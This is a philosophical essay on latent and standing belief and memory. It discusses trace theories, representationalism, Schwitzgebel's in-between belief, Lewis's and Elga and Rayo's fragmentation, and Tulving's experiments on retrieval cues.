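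The analogy can be partial. Sutton and Windhorst explain that a trace must have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate about the experience. Deutscher's *Memory* (2017) likewise describes the view that we remember something only to the extent that we keep a structural analogue of some aspect of it. Marta's trace may therefore have kept the surname and lost the occasion on which she learned it. This matters because most standing beliefs concern facts, and people have usually forgotten when they learned them. Sven Bernecker has since developed the causal theory in the most detail, and he extends it to memory for facts.

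### Malcolm's attack on traces

Norman Malcolm thought that philosophers should not include traces in an account of memory. In 1963 he proposed that a person remembers that p if she knows that p now because she knew it before. He took "because" to mean, roughly, that she would not know it now if she had not known it earlier. This definition does not mention a state that lasts in between. In *Memory and Mind* (1977) he objected that talk of traces brings a scientific notion into an everyday concept. People could tell whether someone remembered a name long before anyone had a theory of the brain.

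Martin and Deutscher did not accept this sharp division between everyday and scientific notions. They stress "the complex and partly theoretical nature of our commonplace notion of remembering" in a closing remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kent's case supports them. Anyone can see the difference between remembering an accident and hearing about it again, which lies in what happened between the accident and the later account. It is less clear that ordinary speakers have any view about the structure of what lasts. Michaelian and Robins therefore drop the structural requirement from the causal theory and treat the existence of traces as an empirical hypothesis.

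Malcolm's definition also leaves open whether someone could remember a fact years later if nothing persisted in between. Rosen (1975), in *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace*, argued that they could not, given some reasonable empirical assumptions. The most important is a principle of contiguity, roughly that a cause produces a distant effect only through an unbroken series of intermediate events. Someone could reject this principle for memory, but it would then be hard to say what Kent's second accident destroyed.

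Malcolm and John Heil also objected to the idea that traces resemble experiences. Two things share a structure only relative to some way of dividing them into parts, and a farmyard can be divided into objects, patches of colour or distances between corners. Unless the world and the mind each have a single natural division, the claim that one matches the other seems empty. Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher did not need so strong a claim, since they themselves doubted that it makes sense to speak of *all* the features of a thing. This is a fair defence of Martin and Deutscher's text, but a trace's having enough features does not explain why one feature stands for the magician's hat and another for the dove. A trace theorist still needs to explain how traces get their content.

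Critics have also asked who reads the trace. If it were a picture, something in Marta's head would have to look at it and recognise what it showed, which would take another memory. One reply is that a trace is a disposition, a lasting change that makes Marta likely to say "Halloran" when she meets certain cues. Nothing has to interpret the trace for this to happen, just as a gramophone needle does not have to understand music to play a record. This reply brings the trace account close to dispositionalism, although the trace theorist still ties the belief to the state that explains Marta's responses, not to the responses themselves.

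Another reply is to give up the idea that each memory has its own separate record. Langland-Hassan describes the view that a trace is a pattern in the strengths of many connections between neurons, and that many experiences help to set the same connections. On this view, the painter's brain need not contain a miniature copy of the farmyard. But Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that such traces are incompatible with the causal theory because they do not preserve each memory's separate causal history.

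Langland-Hassan illustrates the problem with Lucy, who pictures a childhood birthday party. If she used a trace that recorded only her eighth birthday, she would be remembering that party, even if she thought it was her sixth. But if she uses the same trace to picture many parties, as a theatre company uses one kitchen set for every kitchen scene, the trace cannot determine which party she has in mind. He proposes that remembering combines reusable traces with other information in a process resembling inference, which fits the evidence that people partly reconstruct memories when they retrieve them.

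Shared traces do less damage to the idea that Marta has kept a belief about a surname, because she may have heard the name a hundred times and it doesn't matter which occasion the belief came from. But they do cast doubt on the idea that her belief is a separate item. If the connections that let her produce "Halloran" also let her produce "Hanrahan" and the names of a dozen other neighbours, there may be nothing in her brain that stores only her belief about Halloran.

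### The belief box

Representationalists use a different theory to explain what makes a stored representation a belief, and what the painter's farmyard lacks. Their favourite image is the "belief box", which Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Jerry Fodor made famous. Imagine that a mental sentence meaning "it will rain" can go into either a belief box or a desire box. A walker with the sentence in her belief box takes an umbrella, while a farmer with it in his desire box is pleased to see clouds. The boxes stand for two ways of using a representation, and need not be places in the brain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum stress that the metaphor leaves the organisation of memory entirely open. They think beliefs are literally stored, but in many separate fragments that may contradict one another.

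Suppose a letter for Mr Halloran arrives at Marta's house by mistake. When she reads the name, she retrieves her stored representation that her old neighbour was called Halloran. From this and her belief that his daughter looks after his post, she infers that the daughter should have the letter. She wants to be helpful, so she rings the daughter. The stored representation counts as a belief because it serves as a premise in reasoning of this kind. The painter's trace guides his brush, but he draws no conclusion about his childhood from it.

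In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum leave cognitive science to discover the rest of what beliefs do. They compare belief with gold, which people first identified by its colour and shine before chemists discovered its underlying nature. On this view, called psychofunctionalism, we learn what belief is from the laws that govern how beliefs form, change and cause other things, even if those laws surprise us.

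Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue from experimental evidence that beliefs have parts and an internal structure. In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, though both instructions call for the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by saying that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, which take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this only describes the result.

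They find similar structure in inference. In a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A mere association between the two numbers might be expected to work in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that people apply a rule to a representation with an "if" part and a "then" part.

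Other evidence comes from how beliefs change. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people turn knobs and then asked them to tell the next participant that this boring task was fun. Those paid one dollar to lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. The usual explanation is that a dollar was too little to justify lying, so the badly paid participants came to believe that they had told the truth. Porot and Mandelbaum also report that the painkiller remifentanil's effect doubled when volunteers believed they were getting it and disappeared when they believed they were not, although they were receiving the drug in both cases.

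These results make it hard to treat beliefs as a convenient fiction, and the work on sorting and inference is good evidence that some of the representations we reason with have structure. The results are weaker evidence for the trace account of *standing* belief. In each experiment, the belief arose during the session or was in use when the researchers measured its effects. None shows that a belief keeps the same structure through ten years without being used. Semantic priming, another of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples, does draw on old learning, since people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". But this shows a lasting link between two concepts, which is not yet a stored proposition.

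### Believing whatever one thinks of

Representationalists also disagree with common sense about how a representation gets into the belief box. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, argues that merely entertaining a proposition is enough to make a person believe it, whereas most people suppose that they can consider an idea first and then decide whether to accept it. On his view, which he traces to Spinoza, rejecting a proposition is a separate step that takes effort and can only come afterwards. He allows that belief comes in degrees, and claims that entertaining a proposition raises the degree far enough to affect behaviour if the person has suitable desires.

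His main evidence is an experiment in which people learned the meanings of invented words. They read twelve sentences, such as "A suffa is a cloud", and after each one the screen showed whether it was true or false. Some sentences came with a tone, and people had to press a button as fast as possible when they heard it. If accepting and rejecting were equally demanding, this interruption should have harmed memory for true and false sentences alike. For true sentences, people answered 55 per cent of the later questions correctly without the interruption and 58 per cent with it. For false sentences, the interruption reduced correct answers from 55 to 35 per cent, because people remembered the sentences as true.

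Mandelbaum finds the same pattern when people are warned in advance. Wegner and colleagues told participants that the feedback on their performance would be bogus, then asked them to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones. Participants who received good marks still thought more highly of their own ability at the task than those who received bad marks did.

The results show that people have trouble keeping track of what is false, but they don't show that people believe everything they think of. Someone who was busy with the tone may have remembered the sentence about the suffa but forgotten the word "false", and answered "yes" because the sentence sounded familiar. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, also found that an interruption did not have this effect when learning that a statement was false gave people useful information.

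If Mandelbaum is right, latent beliefs are far more common than people have supposed, and asking about them is much riskier, because a question can itself create a belief. A friend who asks Marta whether the neighbour was called Hanrahan makes her believe, at least for a moment, that he was. If she is too distracted to reject the idea, the false belief may stay. Her belief box would then contain many things she never had any reason to accept, and some would contradict others.

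### The beer in the refrigerator

Even on a more conventional view of how beliefs form, it is difficult to say which ones the mind stores. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, directs this problem at what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, the kind he finds in Fodor and Mandelbaum. He attributes four theses to it:

- Presence: in standard cases, someone who believes that p has a representation with the content p somewhere in her mind.
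- Discreteness: that representation is either there or not there, apart from brief or rare borderline cases.
- Kinematics: rational actions and inferences come about because beliefs and desires with particular contents interact as causes.
- Specificity: each action or inference results from activating particular stored representations and not others that are closely related to them.

Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in it, fewer than 101, fewer than a million, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these at once and be astonished to find one false. She cannot have a separate representation for each. The problem also arises without beliefs about large numbers of bottles. He imagines nine respects in which beliefs about the beer might vary, such as its location,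 price, brand and container, with ten possible values for each. That gives a billion closely related beliefs. If Cynthia had stored only one per cent of them, she would still have ten million representations about the beer.

Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, several representationalists addressed this problem, including Hartry Field, William Lycan and Mark Crimmins. The standard answer distinguishes core beliefs, which a person has stored, from tacit beliefs, which she can swiftly derive from them. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Since she knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that the door is part of the fridge, she can derive other beliefs when she needs them, such as that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

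Schwitzgebel objects that this abandons Presence for nearly everything we believe. It may also count too many things as beliefs, because the answers to small sums can be derived swiftly, as Nadia's digit-sum case showed. Worse, in standard logic every proposition follows from a contradiction in only a few steps, so anyone with two conflicting core beliefs would tacitly believe everything. This is a particular problem for Mandelbaum, whose account of belief formation predicts that people believe many contradictions.

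The best reply is that "derivable" refers to what a person's mind actually derives, not to what a logician could prove. Few people who hold conflicting beliefs conclude that the moon is made of cheese. If the conflicting beliefs belong to separate fragments, the person may never use them together as premises. This reply handles contradictions well but sums less well, because Nadia does work those out in a second or two. Crimmins suggested that someone tacitly believes p when she is disposed to think and act as if she had stored p. That excludes Nadia if pausing to add up the digits counts as thinking or acting differently, but it makes tacit belief depend on dispositions.

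Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people literally believe only what they have stored, and accept that this fits poorly with everyday talk about belief. They treat whether someone has stored "there are fewer than 127 planets" as an empirical question. If she has stored only "there are eight planets", she has to infer the other sentence, which takes time, so she should be slower to agree to it. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a test could work, because sentences also differ in how long they take to understand.

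Researchers could avoid this difficulty by keeping the question the same and varying what people learn. One group could learn that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and another that there are four bottles of beer in the fridge. Both would later be asked whether there was beer in the fridge. The wording of the question could not explain a difference in how quickly the groups answered. But people who hear about the Lucky Lager may immediately conclude that there is beer in the fridge and store that as well, so researchers could conclude little from finding no difference.

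The argument about the fridge comes from Schwitzgebel's chapter in *The Nature of Belief*, a 2026 collection from Oxford he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. The chapter also raises two other problems. First, Specificity implies that some particular representation caused Cynthia to go to the fridge, but it is hard to see what would make it "there is beer in the fridge" rather than "there is Lucky Lager in the door". Second, people forget a name or a telephone number gradually, but Discreteness allows a representation only to be present or absent.

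Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already answered part of the problem about gradual change. A representation can become harder to access while remaining intact, as Marta's may have done. But if the trace consists in the strengths of many connections that later learning keeps adjusting, the trace itself could fade, and their answer does not cover that case.

Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest against the claim that memory contains one item for each belief. It does not refute a more modest trace account, on which Cynthia must have stored something about the beer to believe any of the billion propositions, but need not have stored any of them word for word. The remaining dispute is over whether the stored information comes in pieces that match the sentences we use to report beliefs. Porot and Mandelbaum think the science of belief is already mature enough to supply models of how people store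 beliefs, while Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists have mistaken a cartoon sketch of the mind for its real organisation.

### Otto's notebook

If a belief is a stored representation with the right role, it might be stored outside the head. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who can remember only while connected to metal boxes, which they receive from a factory at birth. The creatures remember as we do, without consulting the boxes, which function as part of a brain. Martin and Deutscher saw no reason to deny that this was memory.

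In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a belief can be stored outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same part in his life as Inga's memory does in hers.

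Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person has written down as a belief. Otto relies on his notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it might be relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he accepts it automatically when he finds it. He also consciously accepted it in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary, since a person might acquire an ordinary belief without ever consciously accepting it, which Mandelbaum would say happens all the time.

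The obvious objection is that Otto has to find the page and read it. Until he does, he seems to believe only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms the belief about 53rd Street when he sees the entry. He is like the student who read the formulae on his own palm. Sutton and Windhorst report Clark's reply that Otto now uses the notebook so automatically that he no more consults it than Inga consults her brain. This makes the two cases more alike, but they still differ because Otto has to see the words, which he could not do in a dark street.

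Robert Rupert points out that psychologists have found highly specific characteristics in human memory that a notebook lacks. For example, learning to pair a familiar word with a new one can interfere with remembering its old pairing, but adding an entry to a notebook leaves the earlier entries unchanged. A psychofunctionalist, who defines belief by such discoveries, has good reason to exclude the notebook. Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher deliberately avoided tying memory to the way humans happen to remember.

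Clark and Chalmers count Otto's entry as a belief partly because he can get at it whenever he needs it. This condition also has an awkward consequence for memories inside the head. Marta could not recall "Halloran" when her friend first asked, so if easy access is part of what makes stored information a belief, her trace of the surname failed a condition that Otto's notebook meets.

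## Philosophical accounts of people whose answers conflict

Marta could not give the neighbour's name when her friend first asked. Other people can always answer, but their answers depend on how or when someone asks. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer what a person believes from what she would affirm.

### The objection from inconsistent answers

Suppose S would sincerely affirm p under one fair prompt and not-p under another, without learning anything in between that could explain the change. On the existential reading of the elicitation account, one successful prompt is enough, so S believes p and also believes not-p. On the universal reading, every prompt must succeed, so S believes neither. In the ten-question example, Marta would say "yes" to Halloran at seven prompts and "no" at three. She therefore believes both that it was his surname and that it was not on the existential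 reading, and believes neither on the universal reading.

Failing to answer a question is different from giving contradictory answers. Jack cannot say who lives in 23-H, but he never affirms that it is someone other than Beatrice Ogden. He has one belief and no contradiction on the existential reading, but he lacks that belief on the universal reading because he fails to affirm it in answer to one of the questions.

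Neither result is satisfactory for someone who does contradict herself. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups but, when she works with a sketch artist, just as confidently produces a fat, beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. If we say that the first witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not, we must say the same of the second. If we say that she believes neither, that is equally true of the second witness and of a passer-by who saw nothing. Neither description would help the police predict what either witness will do next.

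An uncertain person would hesitate, but the first witness never does, so calling her uncertain doesn't help. Suppose she would pay up to 95 cents during a line-up for a ticket that pays a dollar if the culprit had a beard, but only 5 cents while sketching. Her average confidence is 0.5, which implies that she would pay up to 50 cents, and that is wrong in both situations. The majority reading is no better, since the belief it assigns her depends on whether the police arrange more line-ups or more sketches. Survey researchers have a similar problem when someone's answer changes between interviews.

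### Refusing to give a verdict

Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that people are often in a state of in-between belief, where neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. One of his later examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. When he slouches home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about her son. The question is about her standing belief, so her thoughts at that moment cannot settle it.

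A person's conduct can also conflict with what she sincerely says. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet the black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

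Schwitzgebel allows that a simple answer is sometimes enough. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. But a black student advising another about whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't believe it. Schwitzgebel compares her with a computer that runs well except after a recent print job. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games on an aeroplane, but not when a friend wants to print her dissertation. Once we know when the computer is likely to crash, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is *really* stable. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of Geraldine once we know everything she is disposed to say, do and feel.

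One could say instead that Geraldine's belief changes with the situation, so that she believes one thing at lunch and another at two in the morning. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe people's general attitudes. When Juliet is mowing the lawn, she is neither defending equality nor reacting to a student, but she still has opinions about race. She may also do both at once, as when she marks a black student's essay on intellectual equality too harshly while agreeing with its conclusion.

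Schwitzgebel also sees little use in saying that Juliet believes both propositions. We would understand this claim only if we were also told in which respects she acts like someone who believes each of them, and he thinks that this description would provide all the explanation. On his account, nobody can fully believe both p and not-p, because a person who matched one belief's pattern of dispositions well would match the other's badly.

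### A name that fades

Gradual forgetting produces in-between cases without prejudice or self-deception. One example is Schwitzgebel's old telephone number, which he could eventually recall only with a prompt. Moore and Botterill adapt another from Schwitzgebel's writings, about a university friend named Konstantin. At university you can recall his name instantly. Twenty years later it takes some effort, though you might still correct someone who made a close guess. After another twenty years you might let a wrong name pass, but a list of names or a reminder of a vivid incident could still bring back the right one. No single day in those forty years seems to be the day you stopped believing his name was Konstantin.

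Moore and Botterill think we should also ask whether the name is still in memory. They accuse Schwitzgebel of overlooking the difference between failures of storage and failures of access. If a subtle prompt can bring back "Konstantin", they argue, only access to the name has faded. Other mental work can also block access temporarily. On this view, Schwitzgebel is wrong to expect that a stored belief would affect behaviour in every situation.

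They also think that "in-between belief" covers several different conditions. Konstantin's friend has one belief that is hard to access. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power when he is in church but does not defend religion in debates, has two beliefs that contradict each other. Juliet has a conscious belief that is in tension with some other state that affects her without her awareness. The distinctions are useful because each condition calls for a different remedy. A better cue might help Konstantin's friend, but it would not remove Juliet's bias.

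Moore and Botterill's argument about Konstantin holds as long as the prompt does not supply the name. A multiple-choice list supplies it, so you only need to recognise it. If you had kept only that the name was long and began with K, you could still pick "Konstantin" out of a list of ordinary English names. Choosing correctly shows that memory has kept something, but the trace could be damaged rather than intact and hard to reach.

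Schwitzgebel's reply doesn't depend on how memory works. A stored representation may play only part of the role that representationalists require of a belief, so he thinks they too should accept in-between cases. If the image of a belief box seems to leave no room for such cases, he blames the metaphor rather than the theory. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that Konstantin's friend has kept a trace that now has very little effect, but they disagree about whether finding it would settle what he believes.

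The claim that nothing remains to be settled once someone's dispositions are completely described is hard to refute, because a complete description includes her response to every possible cue. If somebody found a new cue that brought the name back, Schwitzgebel could add this to the description. In practice, though, nobody has the complete description. After ten cues have failed, the list of failures alone gives no reason to try another, but thinking that a trace survives does.

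### Nassau Street and the railway

Fragmentation gives a more definite answer, by allowing a person to hold conflicting beliefs in different parts of her mind. David Lewis described his own case in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Even if each deviated by the full 20 degrees towards the other, they would be 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs could not all be true.

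Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments were active in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He counted something as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. By this rule he believed each of the three statements, but not all three together, because no single fragment contained them all.

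This resembles the existential reading, with fragments in place of prompts, but it causes fewer problems. We normally expect someone who believes A and B separately to believe "A and B" and to draw conclusions from it. Lewis denied that she must do so when A and B come from different fragments. He was mainly arguing against logicians who wanted to weaken the rules of logic so that a contradiction would no longer imply everything. He thought that fragmentation already kept people from drawing arbitrary conclusions from their contradictory beliefs.

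Lewis also considered a stricter rule, corresponding to the universal reading, by which something is true according to his beliefs only if it is true according to every fragment. He would then have believed that the street and the railway were parallel, but nothing about the direction of either. He accepted this as a legitimate way to speak, though it means that people fail to believe some things they explicitly affirm. Once the fragments came together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest, keeping the belief that the two fragments had shared and giving up the other two.

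His explanation raises the question of how separate the fragments are. Lewis presumably had many other beliefs about Princeton, most of them useful whether he was thinking about the street or the railway. These beliefs must belong to both fragments or be available to both in some other way. Schwitzgebel similarly objects to dividing people into parts with different beliefs, asking how the parts communicate and how many attitudes they duplicate.

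### A word that ends in "mt"

Lewis said that different situations bring different fragments into action, but did not say which situations go with which fragments. Elga and Rayo's access tables record this, with a row for each choice situation, or "elicitation condition". The first witness's table has a thin, bearded face in the row for recognising the culprit and a fat, beardless one in the row for sketching him. The second witness's table has the faces the other way round, so the tables distinguish the two witnesses even though "believes both" describes each of them.

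Their best example is a word puzzle. Ruth, let us suppose, is asked for an English word that ends in "mt". She thinks for a while and says that there isn't one. Asked whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt", she agrees at once and protests that she knew that already. The existential reading implies that, before anyone asked, she believed both that "dreamt" is such a word and that no such word exists. Elga and Rayo ask why the puzzle was hard at all, if she already had the information that solves it. Their answer is that she could use the information for one purpose but not for another. The relevant rows look like this:

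| Elicitation condition | Information available before she solves the puzzle | Information available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth must say whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | "Dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | The same |
| Ruth must name an English word ending in "mt" | Nothing relevant | "Dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" |

Elga and Rayo describe the "Aha!" moment of solving the puzzle as a change to the second row only, and they doubt that the solver has acquired any new information.

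However, Ruth may have stored only how to spell "dreamt", not the fact about its ending, and then checked the last two letters when she heard the question. Elga and Rayo's table is the same either way, because it records only what she can use immediately. The difference matters for the trace account, because if she checked the letters, her belief about the ending was at most tacit.

Elga and Rayo argue that we would still need some kind of access table if we adopted the simpler view that a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. On that view, Jack has no belief about who lives in 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. But to predict which questions he can answer, we must still say which memories he can recall in which conditions, and a list of these is another kind of access table.

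The table does not show what Ruth or the witness believes without qualification. Elga and Rayo think the relation between belief and the table is too messy for any simple principle. They therefore do not adopt the natural rule, which is Lewis's rule applied to tables, that someone believes p if p appears in at least one row. Instead they offer a rule of thumb based on Schwitzgebel's account, that we should say someone believes p when her table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing p. The first witness may then still be an in-between case. Fragmentation describes her state more precisely than "in between" does, but like Schwitzgebel's account, it leaves open whether she believes p.

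Elga and Rayo's later version of the theory, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), gives the person a separate set of degrees of confidence for each choice condition. The rational choice in each condition is the one with the best expected result according to that condition's degrees of confidence. This gives the right price for the witness's ticket in each situation. The theory also requires some coherence within each condition, so that obvious logical consequences become available as the person's attention shifts.

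### How many fragments, and what they explain

The idea of an access table doesn't limit the number of rows. Suppose the police give the witness four line-ups and four sketching sessions, and each of the eight can produce either a bearded face or a beardless one, so that there are 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns of results. A table with a separate row for each session could fit any of them, so no behaviour could show that it was the wrong kind of table. A table with one row for line-ups and one for sketches can fit only four patterns, because the line-ups must agree with each other and so must the sketches. The witness's behaviour could therefore show that the two-row table is wrong. If the witness has behaved consistently in three line-ups, the police can also use this table to predict the result of the fourth.

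The two-row table also suits Elga and Rayo's advice to keep the rows systematic. They leave open whether one table is correct or whether a table is only a model, to be judged by how fruitful it is. *Lack of Attitude* (2026), a chapter in *The Nature of Belief*, takes the second approach to belief in general, treating statements about what people believe as useful models of their unconscious dispositions. On that approach, two tables with different numbers of rows might both be acceptable for different purposes, and the question of how many fragments the witness's mind really contains goes unanswered.

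A division into rows is more convincing when it also fits behaviour it wasn't based on. Elga and Rayo discuss a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder in recognising what one sees. She could not say how a slot was angled or turn a card to match it, but she turned the card correctly when she went to post it through the slot. We could describe this with one row for reporting the angle and another for acting on it. The same patient could not report the width of a block, yet she opened her finger and thumb to the right width before picking it up. The division between reporting and acting therefore fits her behaviour with both slots and blocks, which would be surprising if it only summarised what she did with slots.

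Even a successful access table does not explain why someone can use information in one situation and not in another. Elga and Rayo's own telephone book example shows this. An ordinary telephone book and a reverse one, which lists people by number, contain the same information. With the ordinary book, you can quickly find a person's number, but you might have to search hundreds of pages to find whose number you have. An access table would record which question is easy to answer, but not that it is easy because the publisher listed the entries alphabetically by name.

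Ruth's memory may be similar. If people search for words mainly by their meaning or their first sounds, the ending "mt" gives her almost nothing to search by. She could then have a single store of words that is easier to search in some ways than in others, rather than information divided into fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of why people have limited access to what they know. The same two-row table fits both a divided store and a single store of this kind, so we cannot tell from Ruth's answers alone which she has.

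Elga and Rayo accept this limitation. They intend their tables to be neutral about the mechanism, so that we can say two creatures with completely different brains have the same information available for the same purpose. They claim only that a table explains many responses by showing that they belong to a pattern. This explanation is real but modest. The police can learn from it that the witness's latest sketch is typical of her sketches, but not why her sketches differ from her choices in line-ups.

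### Blaming the performance

A simpler reply is that the person has a single belief and the conflicting answer is a mistake in expressing it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten her grammar, and linguists call such a slip a performance error. A man who knows his wife's birthday may likewise give the wrong month when an impatient official demands it. It would be silly to conclude that he has two beliefs about her birthday, that he has none, or that he is in between believing and not believing the right date.

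The elicitation account already handles the easiest cases, misunderstandings and threats. If a man says "no" because he misheard the question, or lies because someone is pointing a gun at him, his answer doesn't count, since type C requires that he understand the question and wish to reveal his opinion. The appeal to performance adds something only when the person understands the question and answers sincerely, but is hurried, flustered or distracted. Schwitzgebel regards distraction as a weaker excuse than physical incapacity or a threat, and says that it tends to make it unclear what the person believes. He also warns that if we were free to excuse every failure, we could defend any claim about anyone's dispositions.

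A defender therefore needs a way to recognise a performance error without first assuming what the person believes. Given the same behaviour, the witness's sketches are the errors if we assume she believes the culprit had a beard, and her line-up choices are the errors if we assume she believes he was clean-shaven.

Schwitzgebel considers the idea that we should excuse a failure if it occurs only in a narrow range of situations. This gives the right result for the husband, who knows the birthday whenever nobody is hurrying him. But Schwitzgebel concludes that the idea adds little, because it only restates what it means for a generalisation to hold with exceptions. It also favours whichever response is more widespread, much as the majority reading does. Juliet defends racial equality in occasional debates but shows her bias in everyday life, so on this test her considered opinion might be the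 performance error.

Another possibility is to let people correct themselves. The husband will withdraw the wrong month as soon as he has time to think. Geraldine, however, corrects herself in both directions. At home late at night she rejects what she said at lunch, and in another mood she would take back what she told her therapist.

Someone's first answer may not have been a slip, even if she would correct it to her second answer and not the other way around. Schwitzgebel's student of Spanish, Ellen, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when it refers to a male anarchist. If that word came to mind, she would withdraw the general claim. But she is neither hurried nor confused when she makes it, and in most situations she would make it again. The correction shows what she would think after combining two things she knows,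 which she may not have done before.

A better way to look for the fault is to ask questions where nobody disputes what the person believes. Suppose the official also asks the husband for his own address, and he gets that wrong too. That is evidence that he is too flustered to answer reliably, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about his wife's birthday. If he answers correctly once the official leaves him alone, the evidence is stronger. To be fair, we must also discard answers we are inclined to accept if he gave them in equally bad conditions.

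The police could test the witness in a similar way by asking her to help the artist draw her brother, who has a thin face and a beard. If the drawing also shows a fat, clean-shaven man, the error is probably in how she describes faces, and the police should trust the line-ups. They should also check her line-up choices by seeing whether she can pick out other people she has met only once. If she does well at both tasks, the police have found no performance error that explains why she gives them two different faces.

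## Experiments on cues that recover lost memories

Police can test a witness on faces they already know. Psychologists who study memory have a further advantage, because they choose what people learn and so know which answers are correct.

### Category names and missing words

Tulving and Pearlstone tested secondary school pupils in and around Toronto, most of them aged 15 to 18, and analysed the results of 929. The pupils listened once to a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words each. They heard each category's name before its words, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft", and knew that they had to remember only the words, not the category names. Half the pupils in each class then wrote down what they could remember on blank lines, while the other half had booklets that listed the category names. The pupils did not know in advance that there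 would be two kinds of booklet.

Pupils with the category names did better on all nine kinds of list, although the difference could have been due to chance for lists of 12 words in three categories. The advantage was greatest when 48 words came from 48 different categories. Pupils with blank lines recalled about 16 of these words, and pupils with the category names recalled about 35. The pupils with blank lines then took a second test with the category names and recalled more than before, though never as many as the other group.

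A pupil who sees the category name "crimes" might write "theft" only because it is a common crime. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing on a 24-word list where the category names had made little difference. Pupils given the names wrote 3.1 more words than the others, including wrong ones. Given how often people name the listed words as examples of their categories, only about 0.16 of those 3.1 words would have been correct by luck, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

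The category names mainly reminded pupils of whole categories they would otherwise have missed. Pupils who recalled at least one word from a category of two or four words recalled 2.32 words from it on average, with or without the names.

The pupils learned small facts, such as that "treason" was on the list. A pupil who omits "treason" when given only blank lines, but would write it beside "crimes", is in the same position as Marta before she hears the letter H. Since the two groups differed only in the help they had at the test, the experiment is good evidence that people store more than they can recall at a given moment. It doesn't show that they store everything. Even with the category names, pupils missed about 13 of the 48 words. They may no longer have had those words stored, or they may have needed a better cue.

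Recall also varies when the request stays the same. Koriat describes a 1967 study in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on a list they had studied. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests, so a single test would not have shown everything these people remembered.

### When the word itself is a poor cue

A cue that works well for most people can fail for someone who learned the material in a different way. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) gave students lists of 24 words, each beside a weakly related word that might help them later, such as "train" beside BLACK. When the weakly related words reappeared at the test, students recalled about 18 words. After two or three such lists, the researchers switched without warning to cues like "white", which makes many people think of "black". Recall fell to between five and six words.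 Students who unexpectedly received no cues recalled seven.

"White" is normally a good cue for BLACK. Students who had studied the words alone recalled about 16 with strong cues like this, compared with 11 without any. Thomson and Tulving concluded that a cue helps only if the person connected it with the word while storing it, which they called encoding specificity. Their first experiment gave weaker support. It had no earlier lists to get students used to the weak companions, and those who had studied BLACK with "train" did get some help from "white". The sudden switch in the second experiment may also have confused people. Thomson and Tulving tried to rule this out in a third experiment by mixing both kinds of cue in the same list.

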